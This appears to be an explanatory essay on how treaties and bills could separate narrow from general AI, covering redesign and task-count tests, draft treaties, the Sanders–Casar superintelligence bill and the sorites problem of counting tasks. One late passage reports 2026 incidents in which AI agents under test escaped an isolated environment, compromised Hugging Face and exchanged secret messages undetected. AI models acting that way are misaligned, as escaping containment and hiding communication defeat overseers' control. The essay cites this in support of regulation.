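# Separating general AI from narrow AI in a treaty: how many tasks, how much redesign, and whether a test could decide

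## What separates narrow AI from general AI, and why would a ban need the distinction?

Narrow AI can do only one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player but cannot read an X-ray or translate a letter. The large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies train on enormous collections of text and images, are much more general. The same model can write computer code, analyse pictures and reason through problems in mathematics or law, and a user can switch it from one task to another by typing a sentence.

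Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that performs at roughly human level or better across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including new ones. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive domains. Several campaign groups, researchers and treaty drafters want governments to ban one or both. Most of them would leave narrow AI legal, so they have to decide where narrow AI ends.

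Under one common kind of definition, a narrow AI system performs only a few tasks (the task condition) and needs significant redesign to perform others (the redesign condition). A task here is a piece of work with its own goal and measure of success, such as winning at chess or finding tumours in scans. In *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) uses both conditions: developers train narrow AI for one task or a "small set of tasks", and it "requires retraining for new tasks".

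Neither condition depends on how capable a system is. Aguirre counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as narrow, and thinks engineers could probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any well-defined task. A ban along these lines would restrict the breadth of a system's abilities while allowing superhuman skill in a single area.

### Where the two conditions come from

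Definitions of general AI began with breadth. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions from an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces the passage. Gubrud meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition is based on the range of uses and hardly addresses the effort of moving a system between them, though a machine that acquires knowledge presumably does so without an engineer rebuilding it each time.

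The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and several colleagues later chose the same term for a collection of papers published in 2005, and learned only afterwards that Gubrud had already used it, as Goertzel recounts in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). Definitions have multiplied since. METR lists one from OpenAI in 2018, based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and another based on generating $100 billion in profits. These don't help much in drafting an exemption, because they describe highly capable AI without specifying the minimum that would count as general.

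The redesign condition comes from the economics of automation. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for avoiding disaster, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) observed that narrow AI "often requires major modifications or even a complete redesign" before it can take on new tasks. An AGI could learn many kinds of task, perhaps any kind, without extensive re-engineering. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to develop AGI, since a firm that must pay to rebuild its software for every job will automate fewer jobs than a firm that can use one system for all of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy were not drafting a legal test, and they qualified the distinction. Their use of "often" allows for narrow systems that adapt easily, and they explained in a footnote that they used two categories for simplicity and did not assume the real difference was so clean.

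Goertzel sets a lower threshold. If the context or specification changes slightly, he says, a narrow system typically needs "some level of human reprogramming or reconfiguration" to keep performing as well as before. The three sources describe very different amounts of work: a complete redesign, a retraining, and a reconfiguration. In a retraining, engineers keep the program and feed it new examples, which change the numbers inside it.

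MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can count as narrow or general depending on the test. DeepMind used one design for Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games, but trained it afresh for each game. MuZero is therefore narrow if a general system must take on new tasks without retraining, but looks general if it only has to do so without redesign. Aguirre's own table of examples lists MuZero among the general-purpose systems, with GPT-4 and Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the retraining test in the same essay.

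### Is a language model narrow?

There is sharper disagreement over whether the systems a ban would target meet the task condition. Goertzel argued in 2023 that large language models, including GPT-4, were narrow AI because they could do only a subset of the tasks people had already demonstrated on the internet, and could not apply what they had learned in contexts unlike those. Goertzel conceded that this range was broader than any individual human mind's and so preferred the label "closed-scope". Aguirre considers ChatGPT an example of general-purpose AI. Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on AGI, defines "general-purpose" as anything at or above the level of GPT-4 and asks governments to destroy every such model.

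The researcher who popularised the term AGI classed GPT-4 as narrow, but a campaign against AGI uses the same model as the threshold for what governments must ban.

A related argument is that a language model is narrow because its developers train it only to predict the next word. Aguirre replies that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a surprisingly general system. For a ban, this seems right, because the danger lies in what the finished system can do, and the number of training objectives is a poor guide to that. Goertzel's case is harder to dismiss as a matter of definition, but it concerned the models of mid-2023, and models have improved enormously since. It still matters to treaty drafters because a company could cite it to protect its model from the ban.

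The field has no consensus on whether generality comes in degrees or whether general systems are a different kind of thing. LessWrong's *Narrow AI*, an entry in an online forum's glossary, takes the first view and says language models have a fairly large degree of generality, though less than a human's. Goertzel holds what he calls the core AGI hypothesis, that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building systems with narrower scope. If he is right, a treaty could put its line at the natural gap between the two kinds. If generality comes in degrees, the drafters have to choose a threshold and defend it to anyone whose system falls just above it.

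### What it takes to give a system a new task

When Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote, adapting an AI system usually meant programming. Adaptation here means anything people do to a finished system so that it performs a new task, and the easiest kinds now take almost no effort.

The smallest change is to give the model a new instruction. The next is to add scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure for working through a task. Aguirre's simplest example is a program that lets one copy of a model check another copy's work, and more elaborate versions let a model search the web, edit documents and run code. Fine-tuning is a larger change because it alters the model itself. Developers continue training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's past radiology reports. The largest change is to train a new model from scratch.

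People measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Aguirre puts the figure for models such as GPT-4 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. If everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds, nonstop, they would need something like a billion years to match it. Counting operations is far easier than measuring generality, so training compute is a popular proxy, a quantity regulators control in place of the thing they care about.

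The common definition has both a task condition and a redesign condition because these forms of adaptation take so little work. Suppose a company takes a general model, adds an instruction to answer only questions about income tax, and sells the result as a tax assistant. The product does one task, so it meets the task condition for narrow AI. But anyone who can delete the instruction can recover the general model in a minute, so the product fails the redesign condition. Without the redesign condition, a developer could have a general system classed as narrow by relabelling it.

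### Why a ban needs the line

The first reason is that a ban has to apply before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. *Article II* of the model treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post, criticizes definitions of this kind because a rule that identifies the forbidden thing by the catastrophe it leads to cannot apply until the catastrophe has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. The post calls for a definition based on the features that make the outcome possible, and cites European data protection law, under which a company can be fined for inadequate security whether or not anyone intended a breach.

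The objection slightly overstates the problem with the treaty, since an ability exists before anyone uses it. But no inspector could safely test for the ability to destroy humanity, so the treaty's drafters presume that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt at superintelligence.

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote the 2015 survey with Sotala, gives a reason for an even earlier deadline. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that a sufficiently capable system is already dangerous during the test. If so, a treaty has to distinguish general from narrow AI before training ends, and preferably before it starts. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms, says that a regulatory definition should ideally let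 people tell before deployment, or even before development, whether it will cover a given model.

The definition's two conditions are hardest to apply in advance to the systems that a ban is meant to stop. They depend on how many tasks the finished system performs and how easily it takes up others. A chess program's developer knows both beforehand, but a general model's developer may not. Aguirre's example is GPT-4, which turned out to have many capabilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

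The second reason is that a ban on all AI would also prohibit useful narrow systems. These systems recognise speech, read medical images and predict protein structures, and advocates of a ban generally want to keep them. Yampolskiy, who wants a permanent prohibition on general superintelligence, expects narrow systems to deliver all the economic and scientific benefits, including cures for specific diseases. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. In the post, the lawyer also predicts that states will dismiss any ban that is not precise enough to let beneficial work continue. Drafters can address this with a carve-out, a provision that exempts a class of systems or activities from the prohibition, but a carve-out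 for narrow AI needs a definition of narrow AI.

Safety is another reason to exempt narrow AI. A narrow tool has a limited range of behaviour, so its makers can list the ways it might fail. In Yampolskiy's example, a tester can check that a flight-booking program never picks a departure later than the date of arrival. Nobody can make such a list for a system that does original physics, because nobody can predict what it will invent. Aguirre comes close to defining narrow AI by this difference, describing it as AI that resembles ordinary software in its predictability and range of operation. A narrow system may still surprise people within its task, as when a chess program makes a move that astonishes a grandmaster.

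The argument works for flight bookings but is weaker for the cures that Yampolskiy hopes for. A system that designs drugs proposes molecules no chemist has seen. Yampolskiy asks how anyone could guarantee that inventions based on novel physics are harmless, and the same question applies to those molecules. Being narrow limits the kinds of harm a system can do but does not make every output testable in advance, so an exemption that covers drug design would have to rely on other safeguards, such as the trials that new medicines already go through.

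### Catching too much and catching too little

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who says a good legal definition should be neither over-inclusive (catching things it should permit) nor under-inclusive (permitting things it should catch). The paper also gives examples of laws that failed this requirement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second, which ordinary computers soon exceeded. Officials had to raise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls may still have hurt the domestic industry more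 than they hindered rivals.

Stop AI's proposal contains an extremely over-inclusive rule. The group would first ban neural networks trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), then lower the cap to 10¹² to stay ahead of more efficient training methods. It expects the lower cap to leave room for some innovation in "domain-specific AI tools", but a rough calculation suggests it would leave very little. Training a simple network takes about six operations per weight (an adjustable number inside the network) for each example. In a standard beginner's exercise, a network learns to read handwritten digits. With a million weights and ten passes over 60,000 pictures, training takes 6 × 1,000,000 × 600,000, or 3.6 × 10¹² operations, more than three times the lower cap. Useful systems for reading medical scans are much larger.

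Stop AI acknowledges that its cap would do damage. It proposes phasing out existing systems slowly to avoid an infrastructure collapse, but adds that even a collapse would be better than extinction. Anyone who holds that view will accept almost any amount of over-inclusion and has little need for a careful definition of narrow AI. The lawyer's post also warns about under-inclusion. It compares the problem to multinational companies that follow the letter of tax law and, by the post's estimate, still get away with about 80 percent of what the law was meant to prevent, a rate of avoidance that would defeat a ban on AGI. But the post proposes a more exact threshold, arguing that a ban covering ordinary technology would never get enough signatories.

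## What do existing treaty drafts and bills say about the line?

Campaigners and legislators have written at least three draft treaties and three bills that would ban or restrict the most advanced AI. The drafters focused mostly on describing the systems to be forbidden. Narrow AI stays legal because it falls outside that description, so the definition of AGI or ASI also determines what counts as narrow AI. A company that wants its product to count as narrow will look for loopholes in that definition.

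Ordinary usage won't settle the doubtful cases. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Official American usage could then count a chess program as superintelligence, so any treaty the United States signs will need its own definition.

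### Three draft treaties

The oldest treaty draft, written by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, would put a global cap on training compute. It defines AGI as AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of tasks, not confined to one domain. If a hospital's system could read scans, suggest diagnoses, write discharge letters and plan drug trials as well as a doctor, its developer could still say that all these tasks belong to one domain, medicine. Whether the system counts as AGI depends on how broad a domain can be, and if the argument succeeds for medicine, a developer may make it for office work too. The definition also has no redesign condition, so a system that does one job today, but would do fifty after a week of fine-tuning, is not AGI until someone fine-tunes it.

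Scher and colleagues set a much higher bar, describing ASI as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They wrote their agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, and they want to postpone ASI, perhaps for decades. Taken literally, their definition would exclude a system that outperformed every scientist, general and programmer alive, as long as people remained better at something, such as judging whether a joke is funny. That would wreck the agreement if its prohibitions depended on the definition, but the definition only explains the agreement's purpose, and the working limits apply to training.

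The definition in the model treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website covers AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It has no task condition and only implies breadth, since such a plan would take research, logistics, persuasion and probably hacking. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the world around it. A model that could start a fatal epidemic while laboratories sell any DNA sequence by post might no longer be able to once they screen their orders.

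The draft treaty adds a presumption so that inspectors don't have to settle this case by case. If a project breaks the treaty's limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's agency, the parties must assume that it aims at superintelligence. Nobody has to prove anything about the system's abilities or the developer's motives. Some drug laws use a similar presumption. Singapore's courts presume that a person carrying more than a set weight of heroin is trafficking it, but the accused may prove otherwise, which the treaty's definitions do not allow a developer to do.

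Under this treaty, the treatment of large narrow systems depends much more on the agency than on a definition. If a weather service trained a forecasting model that exceeded the limits without first applying to the agency, the parties would have to treat the service as a builder of superintelligence, even though a weather model cannot plan anything. The burden of applying is tolerable if the agency answers quickly and fairly, but heavy otherwise.

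The draft treaty's rules on adaptation depend on whether a model's parameters change. It defines a training run as any process that optimises the parameters, including fine-tuning, and counts any further training of an AI that existed before the treaty as "post-training". Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change the parameters, such as prompting. So a company that fine-tunes an old general model into a radiology tool is conducting a training run, but a user who gets the same model to do a hundred new jobs by typing instructions is not, because the number of tasks gained doesn't matter. An inspector could apply this rule more easily than "significant redesign", but it leaves out the easiest ways to give a system new tasks.

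### Two bills with smaller ambitions

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

Republican US senator Josh Hawley sponsors the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a guide to the bill, the programme would have to examine systems that can run unsupervised for long periods, match or surpass human cognition in most domains, and might alter themselves to evade human control. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 and has not had a floor debate.

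The "and" suggests that a system needs all three features to meet the definition. If so, the definition would exclude a model that outperformed people in every domain but could work for only ten minutes at a time. That would be a serious gap in a ban. It matters less in a testing law, where a badly placed line leads to an unnecessary assessment or a missed one, and Congress can move the line later.

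The words about self-modification affect the redesign condition, which is based on the assumption that engineers do the redesigning and uses their labour as a sign of how narrow the system is. A system that can rewrite itself might undergo a very large redesign with no human labour. Whoever drafts a redesign condition therefore has to decide whether "significant" refers to the size of the change or to the human effort behind it.

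### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a much more drastic bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Between the announcement and the introduction, the sponsors changed their description of the banned system in ways that would determine which companies broke the law.

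*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary for the bill's announcement, defines ASI as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also counts if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government. The same-day press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

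The sponsors put out another release when they introduced the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The release now defines ASI as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It drops the earlier definition's wording about easy modification and the word "undermining".

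The bill itself appears to follow the later wording, using "exceeds" and most likely leaving out the modification clause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its definition as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, also uses "exceeds" in its report, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Neither report includes the modification clause. The reports are good evidence for "exceeds" but weaker evidence that the clause is absent, because journalists often drop subordinate clauses when they summarize. But the sponsors' own release omits the clause too, and MeriTalk's *Sen.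 Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* did repeat it when covering the earlier summary.

Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" narrows what the ban covers. AGI only has to match people, so the 3 September summary banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. It probably also banned the best models on sale in 2026, which already match people across a broad range of tasks by any ordinary reading of that phrase. This may be why the sponsors changed the wording.

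"Most" is firmer than "a broad range" because it suggests more than half, but the bill would need a list of domains to count against. Even with a list, the phrase "domains or tasks" allows two counts. If the list had ten domains with a hundred tasks between them, and a system beat people at every task in the four largest domains, which held sixty tasks, it would exceed people at most tasks but in only four of the ten domains. The sponsors also don't specify which people they mean. In most cognitive domains, the strongest models probably outperform an average adult already, but they don't yet outperform the leading expert.

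The modification clause was the only part of these texts that resembled a redesign condition. Under the common definition, a system is narrow if it needs significant redesign to do other tasks, while the clause treated a system as superintelligent if an easy modification would make it so. A good deal of ordinary engineering is harder than an easy modification but falls short of significant redesign. A system that needed a month of skilled work to become general might therefore not qualify as narrow, yet still fall outside the ban.

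Dropping the clause shifts responsibility from the developer to whoever modifies the model. If a company releases a model slightly below the threshold, and anyone can push it over with a week of fine-tuning or better scaffolding, the clause treats the company as having built superintelligence. Without the clause, the model is legal until somebody takes that final step, and the offender may be a stranger who downloaded a copy. Dropping the clause matters less for a product like the tax assistant, a general model instructed to discuss only tax. If the underlying model exceeds human performance in most domains, its developer has already broken the law, whatever the product does.

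The clause would also have affected the removal of dangerous capabilities, which the sponsors want the new department to supervise. A developer might train a model not to use these capabilities, and a user might restore them with a little more training. Such a model would still be illegal under "can easily be modified to exhibit", but under "exceeds" the developer could argue that it had complied. An inspector would then have to judge how durable the removal was without guidance from the definition.

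### The pause, the penalties and the bill's prospects

The pause would instead apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to the section-by-section summary that Stan cites, and would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The threshold doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do, so the pause would delay a very large protein model as well as chatbots.

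People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation, and the prison terms would extend to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who recklessly violate the law.

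The vague wording is riskier for developers because the offense covers recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. An engineer who suspects that a model in training might outperform people in most domains, and carries on, could be guilty without meaning to build superintelligence. The vagueness is also a risk for the sponsors, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids.

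The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) remains in committee. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. Casar has spoken of a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

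### Would the bill ban AI already in use?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, on 19 November 2026 that it would. The argument concerns a ban in the bill that is separate from its definition of superintelligence. This ban covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and using it only inside a company counts as deployment.

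The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Casar told reporters that other traits on the list include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Self-modification is the closest reported part of the bill to the lost clause about easy modification, but it covers only changes that a system makes to itself.

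Schlangen's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their 23 September release that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both statements are true, the bill bans today's models. Schlangen also cites METR's early November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen concedes that lawyers might dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

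A court would interpret the law, not the press release. Developers could argue that a model that writes code and runs experiments automates only parts of AI research, while "the process" means all of it. This argument seems unlikely to protect the leading companies, because their models already do a large share of the research work and a developer would have to win on "greatly accelerate" as well as on "automate". Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This is true and compatible with Schlangen's claim, since a small chatbot may have none of the traits.

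The sponsors also seem to want this result. In the release, Casar promised that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", and gave the example of AI developing new AI in place of humans. If AI can already do that, halting it means stopping existing systems. Schlangen's objection is therefore strongest as a complaint about labelling, because a bill with superintelligence in its title would make it a crime to possess some systems that are not superintelligent by the bill's own definition. The bill is also loosely drafted. Casar pointed to it when an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, but Reason found the term in it only once, without a definition.

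For narrow AI, the list of precursors matters more than the definition of superintelligence, because a system can have one of the listed traits and do only one task. A program that searches for better neural network designs automates a piece of AI research. A protein-design tool in a vaccine laboratory might also help someone design a toxin. Poker programs deceive humans by bluffing. If every listed trait counts automatically, a poker program would be covered even if bluffing at cards could never lead to superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of medical breakthroughs. The vaccine laboratory would want that assurance written into the bill as an exemption.

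The sponsors base their case for the bill's broad scope on events from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More than a thousand agents took part, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to complete an assignment. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta acknowledged break-ins by their own models. Sanders concluded that Congress should ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and the sponsors say the bill would hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI had said it would halt development if it could no longer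 operate safely, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments.

These events are a strong reason to prohibit dangerous abilities before anyone builds a superintelligence. The models did their damage during testing, which is when Yampolskiy expects a sufficiently capable system to become dangerous. But the events support the list of precursors much better than a test of breadth. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without having to outperform people in most domains, and the companies' promises depended on safety, regardless of the range of a system's tasks. If the sponsors' reasoning is right, breadth is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous, and the ban should cover some narrow ones. Drafters who accept that would still need to exempt the harmless majority of narrow systems, and the exemption would have to refer to abilities as well as the number of tasks.

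### The texts compared

| Text | Task condition | Redesign condition | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty for a global compute cap (2023) | Human-level performance at a wide variety of tasks, not confined to one domain | None in the definition | Training below the cap |
| MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues (2025) | Smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | None in the definition | Current, safe applications; training within the limits |
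| Model treaty, If Anyone Builds It | None; the test is the ability to destroy humanity | None; the rules on training cover changes to parameters, and prompting falls outside them | Development within the limits, or with the agency's authorisation |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025), as summarised by LegisLetter | Matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and works autonomously for long periods | Potential to modify itself to get round human control | The definition selects systems for assessment and is not itself a ban |
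| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, summary of 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks; or could disempower humanity | "Can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities | No carve-out for narrow AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as introduced on 23 September 2026, reported by Stan and Reason | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks; or could destroy or disempower humanity; or has one precursor trait, whatever its breadth | None reported, apart from the trait of self-modification | Systems under 10²⁵ operations escape the pause but not the ban on precursor traits |

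## How many tasks is "a few"?

Under the task condition, a narrow system does only a few tasks. The number depends on how the person counting them describes the work.

### One model, three counts

If tasks are described as broadly as possible, a language model like the one behind ChatGPT or Claude does only one, which is to take in text and produce more text. Some people count this way. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, an explainer for general readers, classes ChatGPT as narrow AI because it is "limited to the single task of text-based chat".

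A psychologist might count about ten tasks, because the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which many intelligence tests rely on, sorts human cognition into roughly ten broad abilities (newer versions have more), such as reasoning, short-term memory, and reading and writing. Current language models have at least some competence in most of these abilities.

A labour economist would probably count thousands of tasks. O*NET's *Task Statements*, part of an American government database of occupations, had 18,796 entries in release 30.3, which was replaced in August 2026. Anthropic uses the same list to sort samples of conversations with Claude, and in January 2026 it reported more than 3,000 different work tasks, or about 16 percent of the list. This figure counts what people asked for, so it includes tasks Claude may have done badly and leaves out tasks it could do but nobody requested. Much of the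 rest of the list is physical work, which no chatbot can do.

So the same model, with the same abilities, does one task, ten tasks or three thousand, depending on how finely we count. The finest count can also change when engineers rearrange the software around a model. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code, its programming tool, splits coding work into smaller requests, which Anthropic's analysis labels as distinct tasks. A company that wanted a lower count could presumably combine the requests.

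AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind built before MuZero, is much narrower, but its tasks are no easier to count. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes it as one AI that has mastered multiple board games, including chess and Go. Shogi brings the total to three tasks, or one if "board games" counts as a single task. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero could also be counted as three systems with one task each. The count might be zero if the list of tasks included only paid work.

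Even AlphaFold, the protein model that looks easiest to classify as narrow, has several uses. Biologists use its predicted shapes to look for drug targets, interpret mutations and make sense of blurry experimental images, and the third version also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify AI, describes a 2023 scheme that puts protein structure prediction among the clearly scoped, narrow tasks. The same scheme classes image generation as narrow, though one image generator can illustrate a children's book, mock up a kitchen and forge a receipt.

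| System | Coarse count | Middle count | Fine count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 (text chat) | About 10 (broad cognitive abilities) | More than 3,000 (occupational tasks seen in use) |
| AlphaZero | 1 (board games) | 3 (chess, shogi, Go) | Possibly 0 on an occupational list; more if choosing a move and judging a position are separate tasks |
| AlphaFold | 1 (structure prediction) | 4 (proteins alone, or with DNA, RNA or small molecules) | One for each use that biologists make of the shapes |

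### Tasks have no natural unit

These disagreements arise because nobody has found a unit for counting tasks. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text). If "social media" is the right level, the model looks very general, but so do ordinary programs that encrypt data or package it for sending, which have even more uses.

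El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider two ways to make the count more rigorous. The first is to weight each use by the money it brings in, which would make Aladdin, the investment firm BlackRock's trading software, much more general than a language model. The second is to count the functions a program offers to users and other software. They lean towards this method but admit that it isn't fully rigorous. It works well for ordinary software, where each function does a fixed job. But a language model may have only one function, "continue this text", through which a user can ask for thousands of things.

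Requiring each task to have its own goal and measure of success rules out some of the less sensible counts, such as IBM's, because "text-based chat" has no measure of success. But next-word prediction meets the requirement, and so do the thousands of entries on the occupational list.

Counting tasks may miss part of what people mean by generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of the word from machine learning research, and variety of tasks is only one. Another is the capacity to be trained for any task, rather than the ability to perform many predefined ones. AlphaZero's design has much of that capacity within board games, although each trained copy plays one game.

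### Where "few" stops

Suppose the drafters agree on a unit. They still have to say how many tasks are too many, and "few" has no sharp edge. This is the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, which ancient writers credited to Eubulides of Miletus. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. The version for AI goes like this:

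1. A system that does one task is narrow.
2. If a system that does *n* tasks is narrow, a system that does *n* + 1 tasks is narrow too.
3. Therefore a system that does 18,796 tasks is narrow.

The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises after 18,795 small steps, and nobody wants to say which step fails. For example, nobody wants to say that a seventh task makes a system general when six did not.

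Some philosophers think "few" has an exact limit that nobody can know. Others think the word allows many exact limits, all equally faithful to its meaning, and that the second premise fails at a different number under each. A third group thinks truth comes in degrees, so "this system is narrow" becomes slightly less true with each added task. None of these theories gives a drafter the number, but the second implies that a legislature may pick any number in the acceptable range without misusing the word.

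*Defining AI Agents* also reports a proposal to replace the two classes, narrow and general, with five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks mastered. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because five levels have four boundaries and the paradox applies at each.

The paradox is also a practical problem for a regulator, because a developer can use the second premise to expand a system one task at a time. The developer gets approval for a system with three tasks, then asks to add a fourth, which looks trivial, and later a fifth. How a treaty should treat changes to an approved system falls under the redesign condition.

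"Few" is vague about cases that everybody can already imagine. "Task" has a further weakness, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture, a term he borrowed from Friedrich Waismann. Hart's example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubt, and that better drafting could never completely remove the fringe. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and when a surprising one turns up, they often haven't decided what they want.

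Treaty drafters in 2015 would probably have counted the tasks that engineers had trained a system to do, without foreseeing that companies would release models that follow written instructions. "Following instructions" can be read as a single task, but it includes nearly all the others.

### Would a fixed number help?

A treaty could define "few" as five tasks from an official list. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) discusses a similar proposal that Nicolas Moës made in 2022 for the European Union's AI law. Under Moës's proposal, a system would count as general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of listed tasks, for example ten or more, without substantial modification.

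Setting a number does resolve the sorites paradox. A treaty that sets the limit at five makes the second premise false at *n* = 5. The choice is arbitrary, but many arbitrary legal limits work well. Many countries let people vote at 18, for example, even though judgment develops gradually.

A limit on the number of tasks is meaningful only with an agreed list of tasks, and Uuk and colleagues describe candidate lists of very different lengths. An older release of the American occupational list had 19,500 tasks, a companion list of broader work activities had 300, and BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, had 213. Ten tasks would be 0.05 percent of the longest list, 3.3 percent of the middle one and 4.7 percent of the shortest.

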